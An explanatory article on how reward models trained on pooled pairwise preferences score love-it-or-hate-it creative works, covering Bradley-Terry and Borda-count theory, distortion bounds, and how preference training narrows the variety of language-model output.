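# Love-it-or-hate-it creative works and reward models trained on pooled preferences

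## What is a polarizing work, and how does a reward model come to judge it?

A polarizing work is a book, film, picture or story whose ratings cluster at both the high and the low end. Experimental fiction and cult films are the usual examples. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) encounter such works when they train a model to write stories. The usual method combines many people's choices into a single score for each work, including the polarizing ones, and then trains the model to write stories that score higher.

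### Stories with the same average

Suppose ten readers rate three stories on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Story | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarizing | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Scattered | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Rating dispersion is the spread of one work's ratings across people. Its usual measure is the standard deviation (SD), which is how far ratings typically fall from their mean. Someone who knows only the mean would expect a reader to give any of the three stories a 5 or a 6. For the polarizing story, that guess is wrong about all ten readers, since five loved it and five disliked it. A large SD does not by itself make a work polarizing, because ratings can spread widely without gathering at the two ends, as they do for the scattered story.

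If the same ten readers are asked only whether they prefer the steady story or the polarizing one, five pick each. Two steady stories of equal merit would also split the readers about evenly, so an even split could mean either that a work divides people or that it leaves them indifferent. The votes also don't record how strongly each reader prefers a story. A reader who would rate the polarizing story five points higher casts the same single vote as one who would rate it half a point higher.

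### From readers' choices to a trained model

Most preference training uses this second kind of vote. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next small piece of text from a set of probabilities, and preference training shifts those probabilities toward text that people chose. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to stories and shows the order of the steps.

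Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, marking the better one in each. The team then trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict such judgments. It is a "generative" reward model, which writes out an analysis of both stories before picking one; the older and still common kind reads one text and outputs one number. Expert labels are expensive, so the team added pairs labelled by several commercial language models. They excluded pairs that split these judges, keeping only those for which every model picked the same story regardless of which came first. The finished reward model agreed with human judgments 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

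The generator, the model that writes, is trained last. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, the generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each receives a reward. Training repeatedly makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. No reader takes part in this stage, so the generator gets information about readers only through the reward model's judgment and cannot recover what the reward model dropped.

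### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most reward models that output a number rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. Write r(a) for the score of text a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

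Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the observed choices look probable under this formula. For each pair, training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When the chosen text already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores, but when it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is strong. If a hundred people judge the same pair and 70 of them prefer a, the loss over all hundred choices is lowest when a's score is 0.85 higher. If they split 50 to 50, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

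The formula has a score, r, for each text but no term for the person choosing. A pooled reward model is one that developers fit to many raters' choices with this formula, without knowing who made which choice. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), this approach assumes that every output has one true, fixed value and that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases toward two outputs follows the same bell-shaped distribution (the logistic) for every pair. A polarizing work breaks this last assumption because its readers' biases are large and fall into two clusters, while those for the steady story are small. The model has no parameter that can represent this difference. Sun and colleagues also point out that the same formula follows if the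 scores are fixed and the judging itself is random. A good fit is therefore no evidence about whether people disagreed because they like different things or because each of them was half guessing.

Ignoring who made each choice matters more when people's choices differ a lot, as they seem to with fiction. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers each pick the excerpt they preferred from each of 100 pairs of 150-word literary excerpts, with three readers for each pair. Agreement averaged 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Reward models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices 75.8% of the time, while a model trained on majority votes predicted majority votes 67.7% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because Chung and colleagues reported each model's accuracy at the point in training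 where its test accuracy was highest. This inflates the accuracy of the personal models, which were tested on at most ten choices at a time, more than that of the pooled model, which was tested on up to 200.

The make-up of the pool can also change which text wins. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI-written excerpts with the work of expert human writers. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing had an estimated 32% chance of preferring the style of excerpts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from a prompt alone. For college-educated general readers, the figure was 53%. A company that hired only the creative writing graduates would train its model away from those excerpts, whereas the general readers' votes would be almost evenly split.

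### LitBench, a reward model for stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives a practical example of a pooled reward model for fiction. Its labels come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts and other users answer with stories. Of two stories, the one with more upvotes counted as preferred. The team dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that its lead could not come from having been up longer. Winners still tended to be longer, so the team removed pairs until the longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

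Fein and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model and best generative reward model each picked the more upvoted story in 78% of the test pairs. The strongest off-the-shelf judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. The reward models performed worse outside this test set. The researchers had OpenAI models write new stories for 40 of the prompts, then asked 46 crowd-workers to choose between the stories their reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers agreed with the reward model 56.4% of the time. On five outside benchmarks that consist largely of edited AI text, the same line of models scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

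An upvote total is an extreme case of pooling. Forty upvotes may come from forty people who mildly approved of a story or forty who loved it, and the total leaves out readers who hated it and moved on. Fein and colleagues concede that adding up votes reduces creative quality to "a single axis of comparison". In the 2025 version they went further and described the labels as the "consensus preferences" of Reddit's users, who skew male, educated and middle-aged according to the surveys cited in the paper.

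Progress since then has been uneven. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available reward models on LitBench's test, where they scored between 57% and 70%. Their own best model reached 69.6%, although its training data included LitBench's training pairs. These are general-purpose judges, and the specialized model from 2025 still beats them on its own test. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in which the reward model must find the preferred story among four, so guessing earns 25%. The best existing model scored 66.3%, and their own model, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, scored 75.0%. Four language models initially chose most of the test's answers by majority vote, and people then checked them, so this test also measures agreement with a consensus.

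Studies disagree on whether reward models predict preferences more accurately when they reason in writing first. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a benchmark that removes objective signs of quality to isolate subjective preference. It reports 52.7% accuracy for models that output only a number and 81.8% for generative models that reason first. Fein and colleagues had found the reverse on Reddit stories, where written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The benefit of reasoning may depend on the kind of text and on who supplied the labels.

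The largest newer dataset, from Spangher, Huang and colleagues' *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), includes 96,000 r/WritingPrompts stories with 5.7 million upvotes. Their full model ranks a popular story above an unpopular one about 79% of the time, and that figure falls toward 73% as they remove cues unrelated to quality. The study's equation for preference is more relevant to polarizing works. It has one term for what a program can check, one for what people can put into words, one for what they share but cannot articulate, and one for "noise & personal preference." The last term groups one reader's devotion to a strange story with another reader's careless click. Newer reward models differ in how well they predict the group's choice, but that choice is still their target.

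### Three kinds of spread

People who discuss rewarding "variance" in creative work can mean quite different things, and the differences decide what such a reward would do.

The table of ratings showed how scores for the same work vary from reader to reader. Part of this spread is taste variance, disagreement that persists because people like different things. The rest is rating noise, the variation that would appear even if the same person rated the same story again.

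One reader is enough to measure the spread across works from one model. Suppose an editor rates fifty stories that a model wrote from the same prompt. If the ratings range from 2 to 9, the model is erratic, and if they are all 6, it is dependable. In either case, every other reader could agree with the editor about each story, so an erratic model doesn't necessarily write polarizing works.

Uncertainty from too little data lies with the person or program making the estimate. Sun and colleagues note that ordinary reward modeling compares each output with another only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by public vote, had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A story that wins its only comparison might be the favorite of every reader or of just one, so a reward model has to estimate its appeal by generalizing from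 other texts. More votes reduce this uncertainty. If ten readers split five to five, the share of all readers who prefer the story could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. If a thousand readers split evenly, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. The thousand readers disagree as much as the ten did, but the estimate of how readers divide is more precise.

A developer who confuses these might try to encourage polarizing fiction by adding a bonus for the reward model's own uncertainty. That bonus would reward text unlike anything in the training data, whether or not any reader would love it.

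### Divisive or mediocre?

Under suitable conditions, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks works by their Borda count, which is each work's average chance of being preferred to the others over all raters. A story that half the readers put first and half put last therefore lands in the middle, level with one that everyone ranks in the middle. Whether it should depends on what the score is for. An editor who must send one story to every subscriber has good reason to count the readers who will hate it. Someone looking through a hundred stories for one to love can close the bad ones after a page, so a ranking that puts these two stories level loses the information that reader needs.

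## What does a pooled Bradley-Terry model compute when raters disagree?

When raters disagree, a pooled Bradley-Terry model still has to give each work a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that score represents. Its theory starts from hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In a pooled dataset, the rater's identity is hidden context, and so is the day of the week if it changes what people choose.

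In their notation, u(a, z) is the value of work a in context z. For fiction, z can stand for the reader and u(a, z) for the rating that reader would give. The choices then carry only one fact about each pair of works:

p(a, b) = the share of readers for whom u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with a tie counting as half

Each reader in this setup picks whichever work they would rate higher. A momentary lapse counts as part of z, so the theory covers both differences in taste and noise in the ratings. The Borda count of work a is the average of p(a, b) over the other works.

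### A safe, a divisive and a shocking work

Take three works and a large pool of readers. Liking B makes a reader neither more nor less likely to like S.

| Work | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 6 from everyone | 6.0 |
| B (divisive) | 10 from 40%, 4 from 60% | 6.4 |
| S (shocking) | 9 from 20%, 1 from 80% | 2.6 |

B has the highest mean. To get the Borda counts, start with the pairs:

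- **A against B:** The 60% of readers who give B a 4 prefer A, so A wins 60% of comparisons.
- **A against S:** The 80% who give S a 1 prefer A, so A wins 80%.
- **B against S:** The 40% who give B a 10 prefer it whatever they think of S. Of the 60% who give B a 4, four in five give S a 1 and so still prefer B. B wins 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 88%.

| Work | Beats A | Beats B | Beats S | Borda count |
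|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 80% | (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70 |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | (0.40 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.64 |
| S | 20% | 12% | – | (0.20 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.16 |

A pooled reward model would score A above B, although B has the higher mean rating. The average preference that people often say a reward model learns is the Borda count, not the mean rating. If the developers had instead collected ratings and fitted the scores to them by least squares, the scores would have converged on the mean ratings and B would have come first.

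### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that the fitted scores always rank works by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Training stops when changing a work's score no longer lowers the loss. At that point, the work's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate. Because the predicted average rises with the score, a work with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

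In the example, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.19 above B's and B's is 1.57 above S's. The formula then predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, A beats S 85% of the time and B beats S 83% of the time. The real figures are 60%, 80% and 88%, so all three predictions are wrong. But the predicted win rates average 70% for A, 64% for B and 16% for S, which exactly match the real averages.

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and real win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Zermelo assumed that results follow the formula, but the theorem doesn't require this, so it still applies when readers have conflicting tastes.

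This result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each work. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many texts share, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one output above another even when every rater preferred the other. The Borda count is therefore best read as the training loss's target, which an actual reward model only approximates.

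### When the ranking matches the mean rating

By Theorem 3.2, the pooled score and the mean rating rank works in the same order if the residuals (each reader's rating minus the work's mean rating) are independent from work to work and follow the same distribution for every work. The theorem excludes some unusual distributions. Competent, conventional stories might come close to meeting this condition, with each one's ratings scattered in much the same way around its mean. Works A and B don't meet it, because A's residuals are all 0 while B's are either +3.6 or −2.4.

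Unequal spread can change the ranking even when ratings are symmetrical. Suppose every rival gets a 5 from everyone, and a story's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 7. The story wins 98% of its comparisons if the SD is 1, but only 69% if the SD is 4. For a story with a mean of 3, the wider spread raises the win rate from 2% to 31%. High dispersion therefore lowers a good work's score and raises a poor one's.

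Theorem 3.4 shows that no method can recover the means from the same choices in every case. In a version of the proof on a ten-point scale, everyone gives one work a 5, and half the readers prefer a second work to it while half don't. The second work's ratings might be 8 and 4, for a mean of 6, or 6 and 2, for a mean of 4. Both possibilities produce the same even split, however many readers take part, so any method that always gives the same answer to the same data must get one of them wrong.

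### Percentiles instead of ratings

Proposition 3.5 shows where the intensity goes. A work's Borda count equals its average percentile, where each reader's percentile for a work is the share of the other works that they rate lower. (The original definition also compares a work with itself and counts that as a tie, which changes the numbers but not the order.) The example has four kinds of reader:

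| Readers who like | Share | Order | A's percentile | B's percentile | S's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both B and S | 8% | B, S, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| only B | 32% | B, A, S | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| only S | 12% | S, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 48% | A, B, S | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.70** | **0.64** | **0.16** |

A reader can't rank B higher than first, however much they love it. Stronger dislike can also leave the percentiles unchanged. If the 60% who gave B a 4 gave it a 2, its mean would drop from 6.4 to 5.2, but its Borda count would stay at 0.64.

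With many works in the pool, the compression is gradual. If a reader's ratings follow a bell curve, moving a work from average to one standard deviation above average raises it by 34 percentile points. Moving it from two standard deviations to three raises it by only 2 points, so going from "quite good" to "unforgettable" adds very little to the score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about a grant for low-income students greatly helps a minority and slightly bores everyone else. Pooled training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. But they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Another argument for percentiles is that they give every reader the same range. Comparing mean ratings assumes that a four-point gap means the same thing to every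 reader, but some people give 10s and 1s freely while others rarely leave the middle of the scale.

They also tested the theory on artificial data. Each item had a quality a between 0 and 1. Items below 0.8 were worth a to everyone. Items at 0.8 or above were worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so their mean value was still a. These love-or-hate items therefore had the highest means. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at the threshold. An item with a mean value of 0.8 scored the same as one that everyone valued at 0.35, and even the best love-or-hate item only matched one worth 0.45 to everyone. A distributional reward model in the same test predicted a wide range of values for the love-or-hate items.

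### When a divisive work wins

The pooled score can still rank a divisive work above a safe one. If a share f of readers prefer a work to everything else in the pool and the rest like it least, its Borda count is f. A safe work that every reader places at percentile q has a Borda count of q. The divisive work therefore ranks higher whenever f is greater than q, regardless of how strongly readers feel. To outrank a safe work at everyone's 70th percentile, it must be the favorite of more than 70% of readers.

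A majority who mildly like a work can therefore outvote a minority who detest it. If we replace B with a work C that 60% of readers rate 7 and 40% rate 2, C's mean rating is 5, one point below A's. But C beats A 60% of the time and S 80% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.70 to A's 0.60. The pooled model would rank C above A, even though two in five readers strongly dislike C and everyone finds A decent.

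Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count lowers the rank of polarizing responses and can favor bland ones over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues that a model may come to feel like "the safe average" because of its training loss, not only because of safety tuning. Both descriptions fit B, whose fans are a minority, but not C, so the pooled score also doesn't reliably protect readers from stories they would hate. A developer who wanted that protection could use Nash welfare, which multiplies people's ratings together and so gives more weight to low ones. Expressed as a typical rating, it gives A 6.0, B 5.8 and C 4.2. The pooled model agrees with this measure about B but not about C, because it doesn't use the ratings of either story.

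When there are more than two items, one can beat each of the others and still not have the highest Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of people value one item at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second item is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first item beats each of the others 60% of the time and has more than twice the mean value of either. But the Borda count averages an item's win rates, so the first item scores 0.60, while the second scores 0.65 because it beats the first 40% of the time and the third 90% of the time.

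Some developers remove those margins before training by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks works by how many pairwise contests they win by majority. Copeland's rule would put the loved item first in that case and would still put A ahead of B. So this step, which may look like routine data cleaning, can determine whether a divisive work with majority support ranks first.

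### The choice of rivals

A Borda count also depends on which other works are in the pool. If two near-copies of S join the pool, making three such works, A's count becomes (0.60 + 3 × 0.80) / 4 = 0.75, and B's becomes (0.40 + 3 × 0.88) / 4 = 0.76. B now ranks first, although no reader has changed their mind about A or B. B gains more from the copies because it beats S by a wider margin than A does.

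This is a practical problem for generated fiction, since a language model asked for many stories often produces variations on a few. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble many others. It requires a measure of how similar two texts are, so somebody has to decide when two stories count as the same.

Raters can exploit the same dependence by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count as a voting rule. Suppose the 32% of readers who like only B claim to prefer S to A. A now beats S 48% of the time, and its Borda count falls to (0.60 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.54. B's count stays at 0.64, so B wins. Paid raters who see a few random pairs have little reason to misreport, but a fan community voting on a public site might do it.

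### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much satisfaction a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. It uses a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the average utility of the best available option divided by the average utility of the option the method chooses, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. At 2, people might get half the average satisfaction they could have had. Choosing A over B in the example gives a ratio of 6.4 / 6, or 1.07, so the worst cases must look quite different from this one.

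Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and picks a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry loss. A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a reader has a 99% chance of picking a work with utility 1 over one with utility 0, but only a 62% chance of picking a work with utility 0.6 over one with utility 0.5.

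That randomness carries information about intensity, because raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Suppose readers who would rate A two points above B choose A 65% of the time, and those who would rate B four points above A choose B 77% of the time. B's share of the votes is then 0.40 × 0.77 + 0.60 × 0.35, or about 52%, up from 40%. If the same degree of randomness applies to the comparisons with S, B's Borda count slightly exceeds A's, 0.61 to 0.60, so the divisive work does better when raters choose less consistently.

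Randomness doesn't reveal enough to solve the problem, though. If each person contributes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof relies on something very like a cult story. At β = 5, let 1% of readers value the story at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 99% value the story at 0 and everything else at about 0.004. The few devoted readers choose it almost every time, while the rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, and every pair of stories splits 50 to 50. The cult story provides 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. Having each person make more comparisons doesn't lower this limit for a pooled Bradley-Terry model.

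Gölz and colleagues showed that when β is large, the distortion of the Borda count, and therefore of pooled training, is at least about β and at most of the order of β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to twice the limit for any method. At β = 10, this improves the guarantee from 25 to 10, while no method can guarantee less than 5. Alipour and Goyal also found that rules counting only first choices can do much worse. Plurality picks the work with the most first choices, and its worst-case distortion can keep growing as more works are added, up to a bound that is exponential in β. The Borda count's losses stay bounded because it also counts lower-ranked choices, the same choices that seem to hold B back.

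Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each output a single score. This helps some divisive works and not others. It would pick the item that 60% of people valued at 10, since that item beats all its rivals. In the example with A, B and S, it would always pick A, which also beats all its rivals. B would never be picked, despite the better guarantee, because it lacks majority support.

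Pooled training has a further weakness when developers keep the trained model close to the one it started from, as they normally do. Gölz and colleagues describe a population in which most people love one option, mildly like a second and see no value in a third, which a tiny minority adores. Nearly all comparisons involve the popular option. The other two usually lose to it, but the third loses slightly less often because its fans choose it so reliably, so it scores higher than the second. If the starting model almost never produces the popular option, training mainly affects the balance between the other two and shifts it toward the third, which hardly anyone likes. The error here therefore favors the cult work, and the distortion grows exponentially with β. The construction depends on raters comparing a very different mix of outputs from the one the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues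 leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match.

These are worst cases, and the losses measured on real ratings are smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one perfectly consistent choice from each person in the training data. In theory, distortion has no upper limit under those conditions, but Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random did better by this measure, at 1.12, because the learned choice suited the population as a whole but left several groups worse off. The researchers' own method, which gives different groups different mixes, reached 1.08. Coffee may divide people less than experimental fiction does, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of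 the ratings.

Giving different readers different works can matter more than choosing the best single work. In the example, the average is 6.0 if everyone gets A and 6.4 if everyone gets B, but 7.96 if each reader gets their favorite of the three works. The method of Brodkey and colleagues can capture part of such a gain only if the known groups reflect taste, and categories such as age or gender may be poor predictors of who loves a strange novel.

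Other researchers have looked for data that would recover the missing strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, kept together, can reveal how many people hold each kind of preference if preferences have a fairly simple structure. They also point to response times, which carry information about how strongly people feel. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes measuring how much people would pay for one response over another, partly because raters often don't know how to put a number on quality. For a story, that would at least distinguish readers who would pay for a copy from those who chose it only because they disliked the alternative.

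## Does training on the pooled score push creative output toward the middle?

A reward model that scores a safe story slightly above a divisive one does little harm if a website only uses the scores to sort a list, because readers can still find both stories. Training on those scores has a bigger effect because it changes how often a language model writes each kind of story. Under the usual training objective, even a small difference in score can lead the model to write the safe kind almost every time.

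### How a small lead grows

Developers rarely train a model on reward alone. They also penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started with. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

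where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible solution. Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of output y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1)

At the optimum this rate is the same for every output, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would improve the total. Solving for π gives

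π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output starts with its old probability, which training multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and 60% of readers prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the first story log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, above the second. After training, the odds of getting the first story are 1.5 to the power of 1/β:

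| β | Odds in favor of the first story | How often the model writes the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 0.03% |

At β = 1, the model writes each story as often as readers prefer it. At β = 0.1, 40% of readers prefer a story that the model almost never writes. (These values assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

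The same calculation works for the safe story A, the divisive story B and the shocking story S from the previous section. If all three start out equally likely, the model trained at β = 1 writes A 50% of the time, B 41% and S 9%. At β = 0.1, A rises to 87%, B falls to 13%, and S appears about once in 50 million outputs, although a fifth of readers would give it a 9.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model. It analyzes outputs that are either valid or invalid, but the same reasoning applies to small differences in a story's score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. Without the penalty, a model gets the highest average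 reward by writing the top-scoring story every time, however small its lead. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar ones.

Training may not preserve both stories even if they earn equal rewards. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyzed GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. GRPO doesn't systematically favor either of two outputs with equal rewards, but chance differences in which ones the model samples can still shift the balance between them. If no other term in the objective counteracts this shift, one of them can disappear. The paper's examples are correct solutions to reasoning problems, which receive equal rewards far more often than stories do.

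Hiring more raters doesn't solve this problem, because the formula amplifies a precisely measured 60/40 split just as strongly.

### Picking the best of several drafts

Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the model is equally likely to write either of two stories, the program keeps the lower-scoring one only when every draft is that story. The chance of that is 6% with four drafts and less than 0.002% with 16.

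The size of the lead makes no difference here, because the program uses only the order of the scores. It picks a story that 51% of readers prefer just as reliably as one that 99% prefer. This selection also compounds the effect of training. If training at β = 0.1 has already reduced the second story to 1.7% of outputs, picking the best of four drafts reduces it to about one in 12 million.

Both methods also amplify the reward model's errors, and scores from a model like *LitBench*'s often differ from readers' judgments of newly generated stories. An undeserved lead in score, perhaps from a stylistic habit that the model scores as quality, grows as fast as a deserved one.

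### When does the middle win?

Training on the pooled score amplifies whatever scores highest, which isn't always bland. Work C from the previous section, which 60% of readers mildly liked and 40% strongly disliked, could come to dominate the output as easily as a safe story. Output moves toward the middle when a middling work has the top score, and this becomes more likely as the number of different tastes grows.

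If several equally large groups of readers each have their own favorite style, and everyone's second choice is the same generic style, the generic style loses to each favorite only among that favorite's fans. With two groups, it ties with both favorites. With five groups it wins 80% of its comparisons, and with ten it wins 90%. In the five-group case, if all six styles are equally likely before training, the generic one makes up 44% of the output afterward at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

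Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, made a similar argument when it released its FLUX.1 Krea model in 2025. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), a blog post that quotes the company's account at length, describes the "AI look" that Krea wanted to avoid as bright, shiny pictures with waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. Krea argued that combining the choices of a user who loves high-fashion photography with those of a user who prefers minimalist drawings produces a "marginal preference distribution" that satisfies neither. Krea considered large, mixed datasets useful for matters with a right answer, such as anatomy or legible text, but "almost adversarial" for aesthetics.

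The pooled score of two equally large groups wouldn't necessarily favor a blend, as the example with generic styles shows. Krea's argument is stronger for a large pool with many tastes. Its case is also weak evidence that mixed preferences are the cause, because Krea blamed several other things too. One was a widely used automatic scorer for choosing training images, which Krea found was biased toward women, soft textures and blurry backgrounds. The blog's author preferred Krea's pictures to OpenAI's in a handful of side-by-side examples, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of mixed preferences.

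The company's later work suggests that output can narrow without a large crowd of raters. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues report that people inside the company supplied all the human preference labels for the image model. The team also trained a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed descriptions, partly by rewarding it for the quality of the resulting images. They found that such a model can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style", so they added a reward for visual variety among images from the same prompt. When they weighted that reward too lightly, variety quickly collapsed. In-house raters can disagree too, but the narrowing looks more like an effect of strong optimization than of averaging the public's tastes.

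### How much do language models repeat themselves?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, a large study of repetition in text, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts from real users, 50 times per prompt. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar content. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. For each model and prompt, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

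Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words.

Randomly paired answers mostly respond to different prompts, so they have little reason to be alike. They scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. The current version of the paper presents the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a guide to the scale, not as a fair baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from Jiang and colleagues' data. They compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team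 identified different ideas.

Answering the same question accounts for a large part of the similarity between answers, but not all of it. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. In a new test of 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model, in line with the original measurement.

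The reanalysis overturns the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 new metaphors compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers and weavers in 13.6%. In answers that the original team supplied from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So there is one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others, which still shows little originality. Much of the tail in the new data came from answers that gave several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% chose the river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that the team tested.

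Neither study can show whether models' answers are less varied than people's, because neither has a usable set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might also make that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### What prompting can restore

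The KL formula never reduces an output's probability to zero, so in principle a trained model can still write the stories it now rarely writes. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of rewording the request for a metaphor. The strongest described the model as a poet with a taste for startling images. That wording raised the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 within a typical model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all 15 models' answers combined.

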